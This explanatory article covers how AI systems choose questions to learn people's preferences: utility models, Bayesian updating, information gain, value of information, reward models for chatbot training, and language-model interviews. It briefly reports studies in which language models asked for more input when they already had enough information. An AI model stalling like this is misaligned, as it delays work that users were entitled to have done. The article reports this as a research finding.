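# Learning what people want by asking them: how AI systems choose their questions, and how far the answers can be trusted

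## What does it mean to learn preferences by asking?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person prefers by asking them questions or offering them choices. Market researchers use it to forecast demand for products that aren't on sale yet. Computer scientists use it to build software that recommends or makes decisions on someone's behalf. Many of these systems rely on active learning, in which the system chooses each question based on the earlier answers so that it can ask fewer questions.

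A renter might ask an AI assistant to find a one-bedroom flat that costs no more than $2,800 a month and is within a 45-minute commute. These limits rule out some flats, but in a large city many remain. To choose among them, the assistant has to find out how much more rent this renter would pay for a shorter commute.

Each flat on the list is an option, and its rent, commute and number of bedrooms are its attributes. A utility function gives every option a number, such that the person prefers the option with the higher number. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, use the simplest common form, and they name apartment rental as one place to apply it: multiply each attribute by a weight, then add up the results. An attribute weight records how much one feature counts. Suppose that for our renter

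utility = −0.5 × (rent in hundreds of dollars) − 0.1 × (commute in minutes)

Flat A costs $2,400 a month and is 40 minutes from work, so its utility is −12 − 4 = −16. Flat B costs $2,700 and is 15 minutes away, so its utility is −13.5 − 1.5 = −15, and the renter prefers it. Only differences between flats matter, so the minus signs have no meaning on their own. The ratio of the weights implies that saving a minute of commuting is worth $20 a month to this renter. The 25 minutes that B saves are therefore worth $500 a month, while B costs only $300 more.

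Adding up values like this is attractive because it needs few numbers. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) describes a study of credit cards with 12 attributes, such as the annual fee and the cash rebate, each at two to six levels. Those levels combine into 186,624 possible cards, but an additive model needs only 35 values, one for each level, which marketing researchers call partworths. The researchers could estimate them from 64 card descriptions, of which each respondent saw eight.

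### The elicitation loop

The assistant does not know the weights at the start, so it asks. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, write the procedure as a short algorithm: pick a pair of cases, record which one the person prefers, refit the model to all the answers so far, and repeat until the questions run out. Each question is a pairwise comparison. One of their examples concerns two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has waited five years, has three elderly dependents and works 10 hours a week. Patient B has waited one year, has no elderly dependents and works 30 hours a week. Both would gain 25 years of life. The loop can also use pairs drawn at random. Active learning changes only how the pair is picked, typically by looking for the one whose answer would give the system the most information.

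Refitting requires a response model, meaning an assumption about how preferences produce answers, errors included. People hesitate, misread and change their minds over close calls, so a model that expected the better flat to win every time would break at the first slip. The usual choice is the logistic or Bradley-Terry model, which *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course, combines with linear weights just as above:

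probability of choosing B over A = 1 / (1 + e^−(utility of B − utility of A))

If the two utilities are equal, the renter picks B half the time. If B's utility is higher by 1, as it is for our two flats, the renter picks B about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 raises this to 88%, and a difference of 3 to 95%. Raising B's rent to $2,900 would make the utilities equal and bring the figure back to 50%. Doubling both weights would not change how the flats rank, but it would raise the 73% to 88%. So the size of the weights reflects how consistently someone chooses, and their ratio reflects the trade-off.

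Suppose the assistant thinks two types of renter are equally likely. One has the weights above. The other gives rent the same weight but each minute of commuting only −0.02, so flat A comes out ahead by 1 and the chance of choosing B is 27%. If the real renter chooses B, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the commute-hating type from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73%. A second answer of the same strength raises it to 88%. These updated probabilities are called the posterior. Real systems spread them over a continuum of possible weights, but the arithmetic is the same. This calculation also counts the second answer as independent evidence, which is doubtful if the renter is merely trying to be consistent with the first.

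Eventually the assistant has to stop asking and recommend a flat, normally the one with the highest expected utility under the posterior. It seldom needs to know the weights exactly. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, where the assistant has no need to ask about an unknown preference because the same flat is best either way. They tested current language models on such decisions, in flat choice and three other kinds of task, and found that the models often intervened when they could have acted. Of GPT-6-Astra's 321 failed decisions, 303 came on tasks where the model already had enough information. Wording accounted for some of these failures, since spelling out the required form of the answer removed many of the errors.

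Learning a preference also does not guarantee acting on it well. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, gave three models the requests of 150 synthetic New York renters, each with a pool of 120 real listings. The models broke a stated limit in only 1.8% of recommendations. When the request changed from putting the commute first to putting rent first, the median recommended rent fell by $646 a month. Yet the flats they then recommended still cost on average $606 a month more than the five cheapest qualifying ones in the same pool. The more expensive flats may have had advantages missing from the data, but the renters in this test had said that rent mattered most. The models knew the preference but searched the list poorly, and asking more questions would not have fixed that.

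### Three kinds of evidence

A system can learn the renter's preferences from a direct statement, a hypothetical choice or a choice with real consequences.

A direct statement includes any written instruction, such as "rent matters most" or "somewhere quiet". It takes one sentence and can cover things that no list of attributes contains, but it is vague. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reader who says they enjoy articles about tennis, which might mean articles about the professional circuit or advice on their own serve. Similarly, "rent matters most" leaves unclear whether the renter would accept an extra half hour on the train to save $50.

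Hypothetical choices can show how people trade one feature against another. *History of ACA* (Johnson, 2001) gives the example of choosing between a $1,000 laptop that weighs seven pounds and a $2,000 laptop that weighs three. The respondent picks one without having to say how much price or weight matters, and the analyst works out the trade-off from a series of such picks. These picks look like behaviour, and analysts can use the same statistics on them as if they were purchases.

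A choice between hypothetical options is still a stated preference, because nobody pays the $2,000 or carries the seven pounds. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019), in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, class such choices with other ways of "just asking". They worry that the question may trigger a different decision process from the one people use in a market. A survey might show two flats side by side with the commute already calculated, whereas a real renter may be tired after seeing nine flats in a week and remember liking the kitchen in one of them. Survey respondents can also overstate their taste for cheap flats with long commutes, because their answers have no consequences for them.

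A preference inferred from a choice with real consequences, such as signing a lease, is called a revealed preference. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) traces the economic theory of such inferences to Paul Samuelson in 1938. According to the theory, an observer can recover the utility function behind a person's choices if those choices meet certain conditions of rationality. What an observer can infer from a lease also depends on which flats the renter knew about and could get.

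A preference counts as stated when the person doesn't bear the consequences of their answer, whatever the format of the question. If a researcher tells respondents that one of their answers will be carried out, a survey question becomes something close to a real choice. A paid rater who compares two chatbot answers to a stranger's question does choose one, but won't have to live with the advice, so that choice is still a stated preference.

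### Where the method came from

Researchers have disagreed for nearly a century about whether people's answers predict their behaviour. In 1931 the psychologist Leon Thurstone proposed to a meeting of economists that they ask people how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. According to Ben-Akiva and colleagues, Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch objected from the audience because they doubted that answers given outside a market could predict behaviour in one. Wallis and Friedman rejected the whole approach in 1942, and economists made no systematic attempt to use stated preferences to study demand for some forty years after Thurstone's paper.

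Market researchers had fewer scruples and more urgent clients. In 1970 Johnson ran a study for a manufacturer with 28 product features to test, in which respondents ranked the cells of 42 separate tables. Many people given such tables coped by ranking mechanically along the rows or columns. Pairwise questions were far easier, and in the mid-1970s Johnson's colleague Frank Goode wrote a program that selected informative ones for a study of military recruiting incentives, with respondents sitting at terminals connected by telephone to a central computer. By the late 1970s Johnson had the interview running on an Apple II. The program picked questions to reduce its uncertainty about the respondent's partworths and revised its estimates after every answer, which took a second or two. One respondent likened it to a game of chess. Johnson's company, Sawtooth Software, later sold the method as adaptive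 conjoint analysis, which Green and colleagues date to 1985. (Conjoint analysis is the general name for inferring partworths from people's judgements of product descriptions.)

Computer scientists took the burden of asking into account. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treated elicitation as a sequential planning problem in which the system cannot see the person's utility function. At each step, the system either asks a question, which carries a penalty and may get a mistaken answer, or makes the final decision, which ends the process and is rewarded according to the hidden utilities. Planning ahead matters because two questions can be worth asking together even if neither alone would change the decision. Planning also gives the system a principled point at which to stop asking.

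Robotics researchers adopted pairwise comparison for goals that are hard to write down. A person watches two short trajectories, for instance of a simulated car, and says which is better. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights the person might give to features of the driving. In one example from the Stanford course, the car drove erratically before any questions were asked, kept to its lane after 30 questions, and avoided collisions after 70.

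The largest use today is in training language models. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from human evaluators, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a common version, raters compare pairs of answers, developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which serves as the utility function, and then they train the chatbot to score well on it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey of the method's statistics, connect it to the Bradley-Terry model and to active learning, and describe the feedback as noisy, subjective and often different from person to person. Unlike the flat-hunting assistant, which serves one person, a single reward model often has to represent many raters. More recently, language models have begun to interview people themselves, writing their own questions for a particular user.

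### What the method takes for granted

All of these systems treat an answer as a measurement of preferences the person already has. The logistic formula assumes that the renter's utilities exist before the question and determine the answer, with some error. But a person who has never had to weigh minutes against dollars may have no such utilities until asked, and may then form them on the spot.

The preferences must also stay the same throughout the questioning. In Boutilier's formulation, the underlying utility function "never changes", and questions alter only what the system believes about it. The two-answer calculation above depends on this, because it multiplies the evidence from both answers as if they came from the same weights. Keswani and colleagues list stability among the conditions for active learning, along with indifference to the order of the questions. Unstable preferences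 are a bigger problem for an adaptive system than for one that asks at random, because the adaptive system has already used early answers to choose later questions, even if the person would no longer give those answers.

A system may also be unable to represent how someone really decides, a problem called misspecification. For example, a linear function cannot represent a renter who ignores the commute up to half an hour and refuses anything longer, so a system that allows only linear functions will settle on the closest one. Johnson met a subtler form of the problem in practice. When asked to give up durability for a lower price, respondents might assume they would lose reliability too, so the survey counted the same concern twice. When a description left out quality, people could take a high price as a sign of it and appear to prefer paying more. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023)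 describes the corresponding problem in chatbot training as hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' judgements but is not given to the reward model. The response model can be misspecified too. It allows for random slips, but the system would treat a steady habit of picking the option on the left as a preference.

Learning preferences by asking depends on people being able to report what they want. Li, Tamkin and colleagues assume that users can't introspect perfectly, which is one reason to ask for choices instead of explanations. Pairwise comparisons are easier to answer, but they still require some self-knowledge. The renter doesn't need to know how much weight they give to commuting, but they do have to imagine 40 minutes on a train well enough to react to the description as they would to the journey.

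Finally, the preferences that produce people's answers have to be the ones that guide what they do. A renter could have a settled, stable, linear preference for the cheaper flat, report it accurately in twenty comparisons, and then rent the more expensive one with a view.

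## How does a system decide which question to ask next?

The assistant chooses its next question by using the posterior and a rule to score every question it could ask. These rules differ a lot, and some popular ones give the highest scores to questions from which the assistant would learn nothing.

### Updating the posterior

Write w for the renter's attribute weights. The earlier calculation with two types of renter is a simple case of Bayes' rule:

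P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

P(w) is the belief before the question, and P(answer | w) comes from the response model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 1.

When weights can take any value in a range, software can't list every candidate, so it approximates. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues have robots learn from comparisons between movements. Their software keeps a sample of 100 sets of weights, in which sets that explain the answers well are more likely to appear. Boutilier's method instead stores the probability distribution itself. Suppose the assistant gives equal probability to every value from $0 to $40 a month for what the renter would pay to shorten the commute by a minute, and asks whether they would pay $20. If people answer such questions correctly 90% of the time, a yes puts 90% of the probability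 above $20 and leaves 10% below. The distribution now has two pieces, and the number of pieces can double with every answer, so the software has to merge some occasionally.

### Asking where the answer is hardest to predict

The simplest scoring rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the question whose answer the system can least predict. For a pairwise comparison, that is the pair where the predicted probability of choosing either option is closest to 50%. Statisticians justify this rule with Fisher information, a measure of how much one observation tells you about an unknown quantity. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* shows that this measure contains the factor p(1 − p) when someone picks an option with probability p. The factor is 0.25 at 50%, 0.20 at 73% and only 0.05 at 95%, where the answer is already easy to predict.

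The trouble is that an answer can be unpredictable for two reasons. The system may not know the renter well, or the renter may not care. Take the two types of renter from before, the commute-hater and the saver, and suppose again that the assistant thinks them equally likely. It could ask either of these:

- The street question shows two flats with the same rent and commute, and asks whether the renter prefers the one on Elm Street. Neither type cares about streets, so each says yes with probability 0.5.
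- The commute question asks whether the renter would pay $660 a month more for a commute that is 55 minutes shorter. (Ignore the 45-minute limit here.) With the weights given earlier, the commute-hater says yes with probability 0.9 and the saver with probability 0.1.

The assistant gives a yes to either question a probability of 0.5, so uncertainty sampling ranks them equally. But an answer to the commute question raises the probability of one type to 90%, while an answer to the street question leaves both types at 50%.

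Uncertainty sampling can also select the worse question. Flat A costs $2,400 and is 40 minutes from work. If the assistant compares it with a flat at $2,900 and 15 minutes, the commute-hater is indifferent and the saver picks the more expensive flat 12% of the time, so the average is 31%. If it compares flat A with one at $2,420 and 39 minutes, the commute-hater is again indifferent and the saver picks the more expensive flat 48% of the time, so the average is 49%. Uncertainty sampling selects the second comparison because 49% is closer to 50%, even though the flats differ by only $20 and one minute and almost any renter would care little which one they got.

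Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, trace one version of the rule to problems where it made sense. In some regression problems, for example, every measurement is equally noisy, so the noise adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change the ranking. This doesn't hold for choices between options, which are noisier when the options are closer. Houlsby and colleagues cite toy demonstrations in which the rule kept selecting the noisiest cases.

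One repair is to count how much the options differ in ways the system is still unsure about. D-optimal design, which the Stanford course recommends for comparisons, scores a pair by

log(1 + p(1 − p) × V)

where V is the system's current variance for the difference in utility between the two options. Maximising this score shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights as fast as a single question can, at least approximately. For the two types of renter, V is 1 for the pair that differs by $500 and 25 minutes, and 0.0016 for the pair that differs by $20 and one minute. The scores are about 0.18 and 0.0004. The street question has a V of zero, because both types see no difference at all, and so it scores zero.

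### Cutting away possible weights

Market researchers treated the problem as one of geometry. If we assume for now that the renter never makes a mistake, each answer rules out all the weights that would have led to the opposite choice. The remaining weights form a region with flat sides, called a polyhedron. If the only unknown is the value of a commuting minute, somewhere between $0 and $40, the region is a line segment and the obvious plan is to keep halving it. The system asks about $20, then about $10 or $30, and so on. Five answers narrow the value to a range of $1.25.

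Halving the region is best because it leaves the smallest region on average. If a question splits the region into shares p and 1 − p, and all weights in it are equally likely, the expected remaining share is p² + (1 − p)². That is 0.5 for an even cut and 0.82 for a cut that separates off a tenth.

With several attributes there are many ways to halve the region. Toubia, Hauser and Simester, in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2004), prefer to cut across its longest axis, since that is the direction in which they know least. Their method for two options has three steps:

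1. Find the centre and the longest axis of the region.
2. Find the two points where that axis meets the boundary. Each point is a set of partworths.
3. For each point, build the product that a person with those partworths would like best, subject to a budget that makes the dividing line pass close to the centre.

Finding the polyhedron's true longest axis requires listing every corner, which takes too long when a respondent is waiting for the next question. So the method approximates the polyhedron with an ellipsoid, whose axes a computer can find quickly.

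Toubia and colleagues also distinguish choice balance, where the system predicts that each option is equally likely to be chosen, from utility balance, where the options are about equally good for the person. Their questions have choice balance, but the utilities are equal only for someone whose partworths are exactly at the centre of the region, so few respondents should be indifferent. Toubia and colleagues used the method in a study of executive education programmes, where 354 people chose from sets of four, and saw no sign that the questions tired them.

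The method's weakness is that it assumes respondents never make mistakes. One wrong answer permanently excludes the true weights from the region, so every later question explores the wrong part of the space. Toubia and colleagues limit the damage by using the cuts only to choose questions. After the interview, they can estimate the partworths with a standard statistical method that allows for errors. Questions asked after a mistake are still poorly chosen, however, and Toubia and colleagues expected the approach to work best with accurate respondents.

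Roboticists softened the cuts. Their version, volume removal, gives implausible weights less probability instead of deleting them, and picks the question that removes the most probability on average:

expected volume removed = 1 − sum over answers of P(answer)²

Here P(answer) is the prediction averaged over the system's current beliefs. For a choice between two options, the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the person picks the first option. This is highest at p = 0.5, so volume removal ranks pairwise comparisons exactly as uncertainty sampling does and has the same flaw of giving the street question the highest possible score.

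Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question whose options are all identical is a global optimum of volume removal, however many options it has. The method had nonetheless worked well in practice. They explain that the optimisation problem is hard, so the software got stuck at local optima, which were better questions than the global optimum.

Even when the options are not identical, they can be too close to tell apart. In the paper's example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Asking someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would halve the range if they could answer with perfect precision, but a real person would be guessing.

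### Information gain

The street question fails because the assistant could only guess at the answer even if it knew exactly what the renter wanted. Information gain subtracts this remaining uncertainty from the total uncertainty about the answer.

It measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits. For a yes/no answer with probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.47 at 0.9 or 0.1, and 0 when the answer is certain. Writing H for entropy in general, the information gain of a question is the expected fall in H(w):

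information gain = H(w) − average over answers of H(w | answer)

Houlsby and colleagues build their algorithm on an equivalent form:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

In this second form, the first term is the system's uncertainty about the person's answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known. A good question has a high first term and a low second one. For such a question, each possible set of weights predicts a clear answer, but different sets predict different answers. This disagreement gives the algorithm its name, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

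For the street question, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For the commute question, the first term is again 1 bit, but the second is h(0.9) = 0.47 because both types are 90% predictable, so the gain is about 0.53 bits. For the comparisons between near-tied flats, the gain is 0.13 bits with the $500 difference and 0.0003 bits with the $20 one. A question can also be too easy. If one flat is both cheaper and closer, every type of renter will probably pick it, so both terms, and therefore the gain, are small.

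A pairwise comparison yields at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out in *APReL*, a software library for these methods. The choice of question therefore matters a great deal.

The second form also takes much less computation. The first form needs a separate posterior for every possible answer to every possible question, so 1,000 candidate pairs require 2,000 updates before the first question. The second form needs only the current posterior. For each pair, the software calculates the probability of a yes under each of its sampled sets of weights, then compares the entropy of the average probability with the average of the individual entropies. Houlsby and colleagues used this for Gaussian processes, flexible models in which utility can be almost any smooth function of the attributes. Such a function has infinitely many parameters, so the entropy of the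 belief about it is poorly defined, but the entropy of a yes-or-no answer is still well defined. They also show how to count only the information about the parameters of interest.

### Do the questions really get easier?

Bıyık and colleagues noticed that information gain should produce questions people can answer, even without a separate term for ease, because its second term already penalises questions the person would be unsure how to answer. They compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches among obstacles. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of weights to represent users, and both methods chose from 500,000 candidate questions. They also tried a version in which users could reply "About Equal".

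The simulated users gave these average numbers of wrong answers:

| Task | Volume removal | Information gain | Volume removal, "About Equal" allowed | Information gain, "About Equal" allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control problem | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Car | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Tossing robot | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Robot arm | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The system also learned the weights faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks, with or without the extra "About Equal" reply. Users chose that reply 6 to 9 times on average under information gain and about 11 times under volume removal. The response model assumes that people don't notice differences below a certain threshold. At the setting the researchers used, it gives "About Equal" a 46% probability when two options are equally good. The reply helps partly by preventing wrong answers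 and partly by giving the system evidence that the two options are close. When the researchers discarded these replies, learning slowed on three of the four tasks.

The simulated users made mistakes in exactly the way the system assumed, so the results from real people are stronger evidence. Fifteen people answered questions about the simulated car and tossing robot, and twelve about a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question. On a seven-point scale, people rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). These questions also included fewer pairs that people said they could not tell apart, a difference that was statistically significant for the car and the tossing robot. For those two tasks, the researchers then showed each person the behaviour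 learned by each method, and people preferred the result of information gain (p < 0.05).

I would not rely much on the exact sizes of these effects, because there were so few participants, but the direction is the same on every measure. The researchers also had participants start by ranking the task's features, to encourage consistent answers. As Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge, a question is only "easy" according to the response model. If that model overestimates how clearly people see a difference, the method will pick questions that are actually hard.

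### What is an answer worth?

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally worth removing. The renter, however, wants a flat. The value of information measures how much better the final choice is likely to be:

value of information = average over answers of (best expected utility after the answer) − (best expected utility now)

Suppose the assistant has two flats left. Flat X, near the office, is worth 10 to the commute-hater and 5 to the saver. Flat Y, cheap and far away, is worth 6 to the commute-hater and 9 to the saver. The two types are equally likely, so each flat has an expected utility of 7.5.

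Suppose the assistant asks the commute question. After a yes, the probability that the renter is the commute-hater is 0.9, so X is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 and Y is worth 6.3, and the assistant picks X. After a no, X is worth 5.5 and Y is worth 8.7, so it picks Y. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected utility is (9.5 + 8.7) / 2 = 9.1, which is 1.6 more than choosing without asking. Knowing the renter's type for certain would raise the expected utility only to 9.5, so this one question provides most of the possible gain.

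Then a third flat comes on the market, worth 11 to the commute-hater and 10 to the saver, and it is the best choice for both. The commute question still yields 0.53 bits, but it is now worth nothing because the assistant will recommend the same flat whatever the renter says.

Designers still use information gain because the value of information can be hard to compute. Computing it means finding the best decision after every possible answer to every possible question, which is feasible for a list of 120 flats but very slow for a robot whose every decision is a new planning problem. The designer also has to know what the decision will be. Houlsby and colleagues note that this is often unclear in advance, or that people want one model to serve several purposes. The designer of a renter's assistant knows its purpose, but a company that trains a general chatbot on people's comparisons has only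 a rough idea of what the chatbot will be used for.

### Looking more than one question ahead

All the rules so far are greedy: they pick the best next question as if it were the last. The alternative, which Boutilier's planning formulation makes precise, is to give every state of belief a value V. This V is the larger of two quantities:

- the expected utility of the best decision now
- the expected value V of the belief after the best next question, minus the cost of asking it

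Since V appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of all the questions that might follow it.

Two questions can be worth asking together even when neither is worth asking alone. Suppose flat X is again worth 10 to the commute-hater and 5 to the saver, but the only alternative is now a flat worth 0 to the commute-hater and 5.5 to the saver. The assistant starts out favouring X. If the renter says no to the commute question, the probability that they are the saver rises to 0.9, but X still has the higher expected utility, at 5.5 to 4.95. Neither answer would change the assistant's choice, so the question has zero value on its own and a greedy assistant never asks it. After two noes, however, the probability of the saver is 81/82, and the other flat has the higher expected utility, at 5.43 to 5.06. Asking once, and again only after a no, therefore raises expected utility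 by about 0.15, which makes the plan worthwhile if each question uses up less than about 0.1 of utility.

The computation needed for planning grows quickly with the number of questions the system looks ahead. With 1,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, looking one question ahead means checking 2,000 outcomes, two questions ahead 4 million, and five questions ahead 3.2 × 10¹⁶. Boutilier did the heavy computation before the interview, by training an approximation of V that the system can consult quickly while the user waits. Most later systems stayed greedy, looking only one question ahead.

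A greedy rule arguably does little harm when it maximizes information gain. If the questions are fixed in advance, they have diminishing returns, meaning that two questions together never yield more information than the sum of what each yields alone. (The value of information lacks this property, as the two noes just showed.) Bıyık and colleagues use diminishing returns to show that the greedy rule needs at most about three times as many questions as the best possible sequence to guarantee 95% of that sequence's information. They also derive a stopping rule, in which the system subtracts a penalty for each question from its information gain and stops as soon as the best available question scores below zero.

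It isn't clear how far these guarantees carry over to a system that reacts to answers. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), which Bıyık co-wrote, states that no theoretical guarantee is known for information gain. A surprising answer can make the next question more valuable. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the user is a commute-hater, and it deducts 0.22 bits for each question it asks. Another commute question would yield 0.21 bits, so the stopping rule ends the interview. But there is an 18% chance that the answer would contradict the assistant's belief and lower its confidence to 50%, where the next question yields 0.53 bits. Asking once more, and continuing only after a surprise, would therefore gain about 0.05 bits on average after the deductions. The proof of the stopping rule doesn't cover this because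 it compares stopping only with plans of a fixed length. The rule is therefore a heuristic and not the exact solution that the theorem suggests, although the loss here is tiny and the rule stopped close to the best point in simulations by Bıyık and colleagues.

### Learning only what affects behaviour

Choosing questions by information gain can waste them on weights that never matter, and planning ahead does not fix this. If no flat on the list has a garden, the assistant gains nothing by learning how much the renter likes gardens, yet the garden weight counts towards H(w) as much as any other. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) criticises BALD for the same reason in machine learning generally. BALD ignores which cases the model will later have to deal with, so the paper proposes measuring information about future predictions instead.

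One response in robotics is to choose questions by regret. The system takes two plausible sets of weights, finds the best option under each, and adds up what the person would lose if it mistook either set for the other. It then shows the person the two options for which this total is largest, counting more probable sets more heavily. For flats X and Y the sum is (10 − 6) + (9 − 5) = 8, so the assistant would ask the renter to choose between X and Y. Ellis and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that this method finds the best option faster than information gain does. However, the system must be able to find the best option for any set of weights, which can be a hard computation for a robot.

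Ellis and colleagues offer a more general rule. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that says how similarly two sets of weights would behave in the situations that count. The system then picks the question with the highest

average over answers of [average of f(w, w′) over pairs drawn from the posterior after that answer]

The system asks whichever question will make the remaining candidates agree on what to do, even if they still disagree about the weights. Suppose f is 1 when two types of renter would want the same flat and 0 otherwise. With flats X and Y, the street question scores 0.5 and the commute question scores 0.82, which is the chance that two draws from a 90/10 belief match. When the flat that suits everyone comes on the market, every question scores 1 because no answer would change the choice. The researchers also found a way to compute the score by reweighting samples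 from the current belief, which avoids drawing new samples for every possible answer. Information gain is a special case, for one particular choice of f.

The rule should help most when a system learns in one setting and works in another. Ellis and colleagues tested three such cases, always with simulated answers, about 95% of which agreed with the true preferences:

- In an artificial problem with 15 features, 10 of the features followed a different distribution in the target setting.
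- A simulated robot learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. The questions showed one model of robot arm, and the learned goal had to work for another.
- A system learned what counts as good writing from comments on a Reddit forum about veterinary advice, then had to judge comments on a philosophy forum.

The new rule beat information gain in all three tests, by up to 85%. In the Reddit test, the version of f designed for predicting choices did better than another version even on the measure that other version was designed for. The researchers suspect that the greedy approximation caused this. The choice of f matters, but the version that matches the goal doesn't always give the best result.

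### Near-ties that are still in doubt

Chatbot developers, by contrast, want a reward model that predicts the preferred answer in every pair, including the close ones. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) starts from the observation that a system can identify which of two answers has higher utility even when its estimate of the size of the difference is very uncertain.

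Say that the estimated difference for one pair is 3, give or take 2, and for another 0.2, give or take 0.5. Rules that chase wide intervals, including D-optimal design in its usual form, are drawn to the first pair. But its interval runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is already settled. The second interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7 and includes zero. Zhao and Jun therefore score each pair by its remaining uncertainty:

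remaining uncertainty = (half-width of the interval) − |estimated difference|

The scores are −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the system asks about the second. This rule uses both the estimated difference and the width, whereas uncertainty sampling uses only the difference and D-optimal design uses mostly the width.

Zhao and Jun analyse how many questions this can save in a case with d unrelated comparisons, all of them clear except one with a small difference ε. A method that chooses questions only by interval width needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it keeps asking about all d comparisons until the hard one is settled. Their rule stops asking about the easy ones early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 15 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 1,500 answers compared with 115, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

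They also present a second, more elaborate algorithm and a lower bound on the number of answers that any reliable method needs. Again ignoring logarithmic factors, the leading term in the number of answers the algorithm needs is within a constant factor of this bound. The constant depends on how lopsided the comparisons are. It is about 1.2 if no preference is stronger than 88% to 12%, and about 13 if preferences go up to 99% to 1%. This is the first guarantee in this setting that adapts to how hard the particular comparisons are; earlier ones covered only the worst case. A drawback is that the algorithm must finish by asking the raters all its chosen questions a second time, because its confidence intervals are valid only if the questions did not depend on earlier answers.

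Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, with 50 questions per round and 50 repetitions. It predicted held-out preferences better than all five methods they compared it with. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. When the trained reward models were used to pick the best of eight new answers, the simpler rule again did best on average, though some margins were within statistical noise.

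An artificial test of the elaborate algorithm showed how badly uncertainty sampling can fail. Of the 100 comparisons, 40 were near-ties that depended on much the same unknown. Uncertainty sampling rarely selected any others, so many of the 60 easy comparisons were still unsettled after 20,000 answers.

Whether near-ties deserve this much attention depends on the purpose. Zhao and Jun count a mistake on a near-tie as heavily as any other, which makes sense if the aim is to get every pair right. But when an assistant is helping someone choose one flat, it does little harm by confusing two that are almost equally good.

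## How do language models interview people about what they want?

When a language model asks the questions, the designer doesn't have to list in advance everything a person might care about. An assistant that can only show a renter pairs of flats will learn how they trade rent against commuting, but not that they have a dog. If the assistant writes its own questions, it could ask what would make the renter turn down a flat that met every stated limit, and the answer might be something that no listing mentions.

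This freedom makes it harder to calculate which question is best. Calculating information gain requires a probability for every possible answer. A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, but "describe a street you would like to live on" has too many to count. The simplest solution is to skip the calculation and tell the model to ask something informative.

### Letting the model write the questions

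Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people, under the name generative active task elicitation (GATE). They gave it a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to write a question that was informative but easy to answer. The system had no utility function or posterior. After the interview, GPT-4 read the transcript and predicted how the person would judge new cases.

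The researchers tested three kinds of question separately. In one version, GPT-4 invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. In another, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoyed reading about health and wellness. In the third, it asked open-ended questions, such as what hobbies the person had and what made them appealing. They had also tried letting people chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself or strayed from the task.

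Each person then judged a set of test cases in one of three domains:

- 16 online articles, which they might or might not want to read
- 28 situations in which someone steals a loaf of bread, which they might or might not find acceptable
- 54 email addresses, which they might or might not consider well-formed

Each of the 388 participants had five minutes. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. For the articles, two more groups labelled real examples from a pool of 160,000, which were chosen at random for one group and by a form of active learning for the other. The score measured how much each method raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to a person's actual judgements, compared with knowing nothing about that person. Earlier improvements counted for more.

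Open-ended questions beat all the alternatives for articles and emails, and roughly matched the written paragraph for the bread cases. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. In the 2023 preprint, Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that an interview beat the paragraph in only 7 of 10 settings.

For emails, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information. This may be noise, but some participants wrote rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Asking about a particular address might have exposed the exception.

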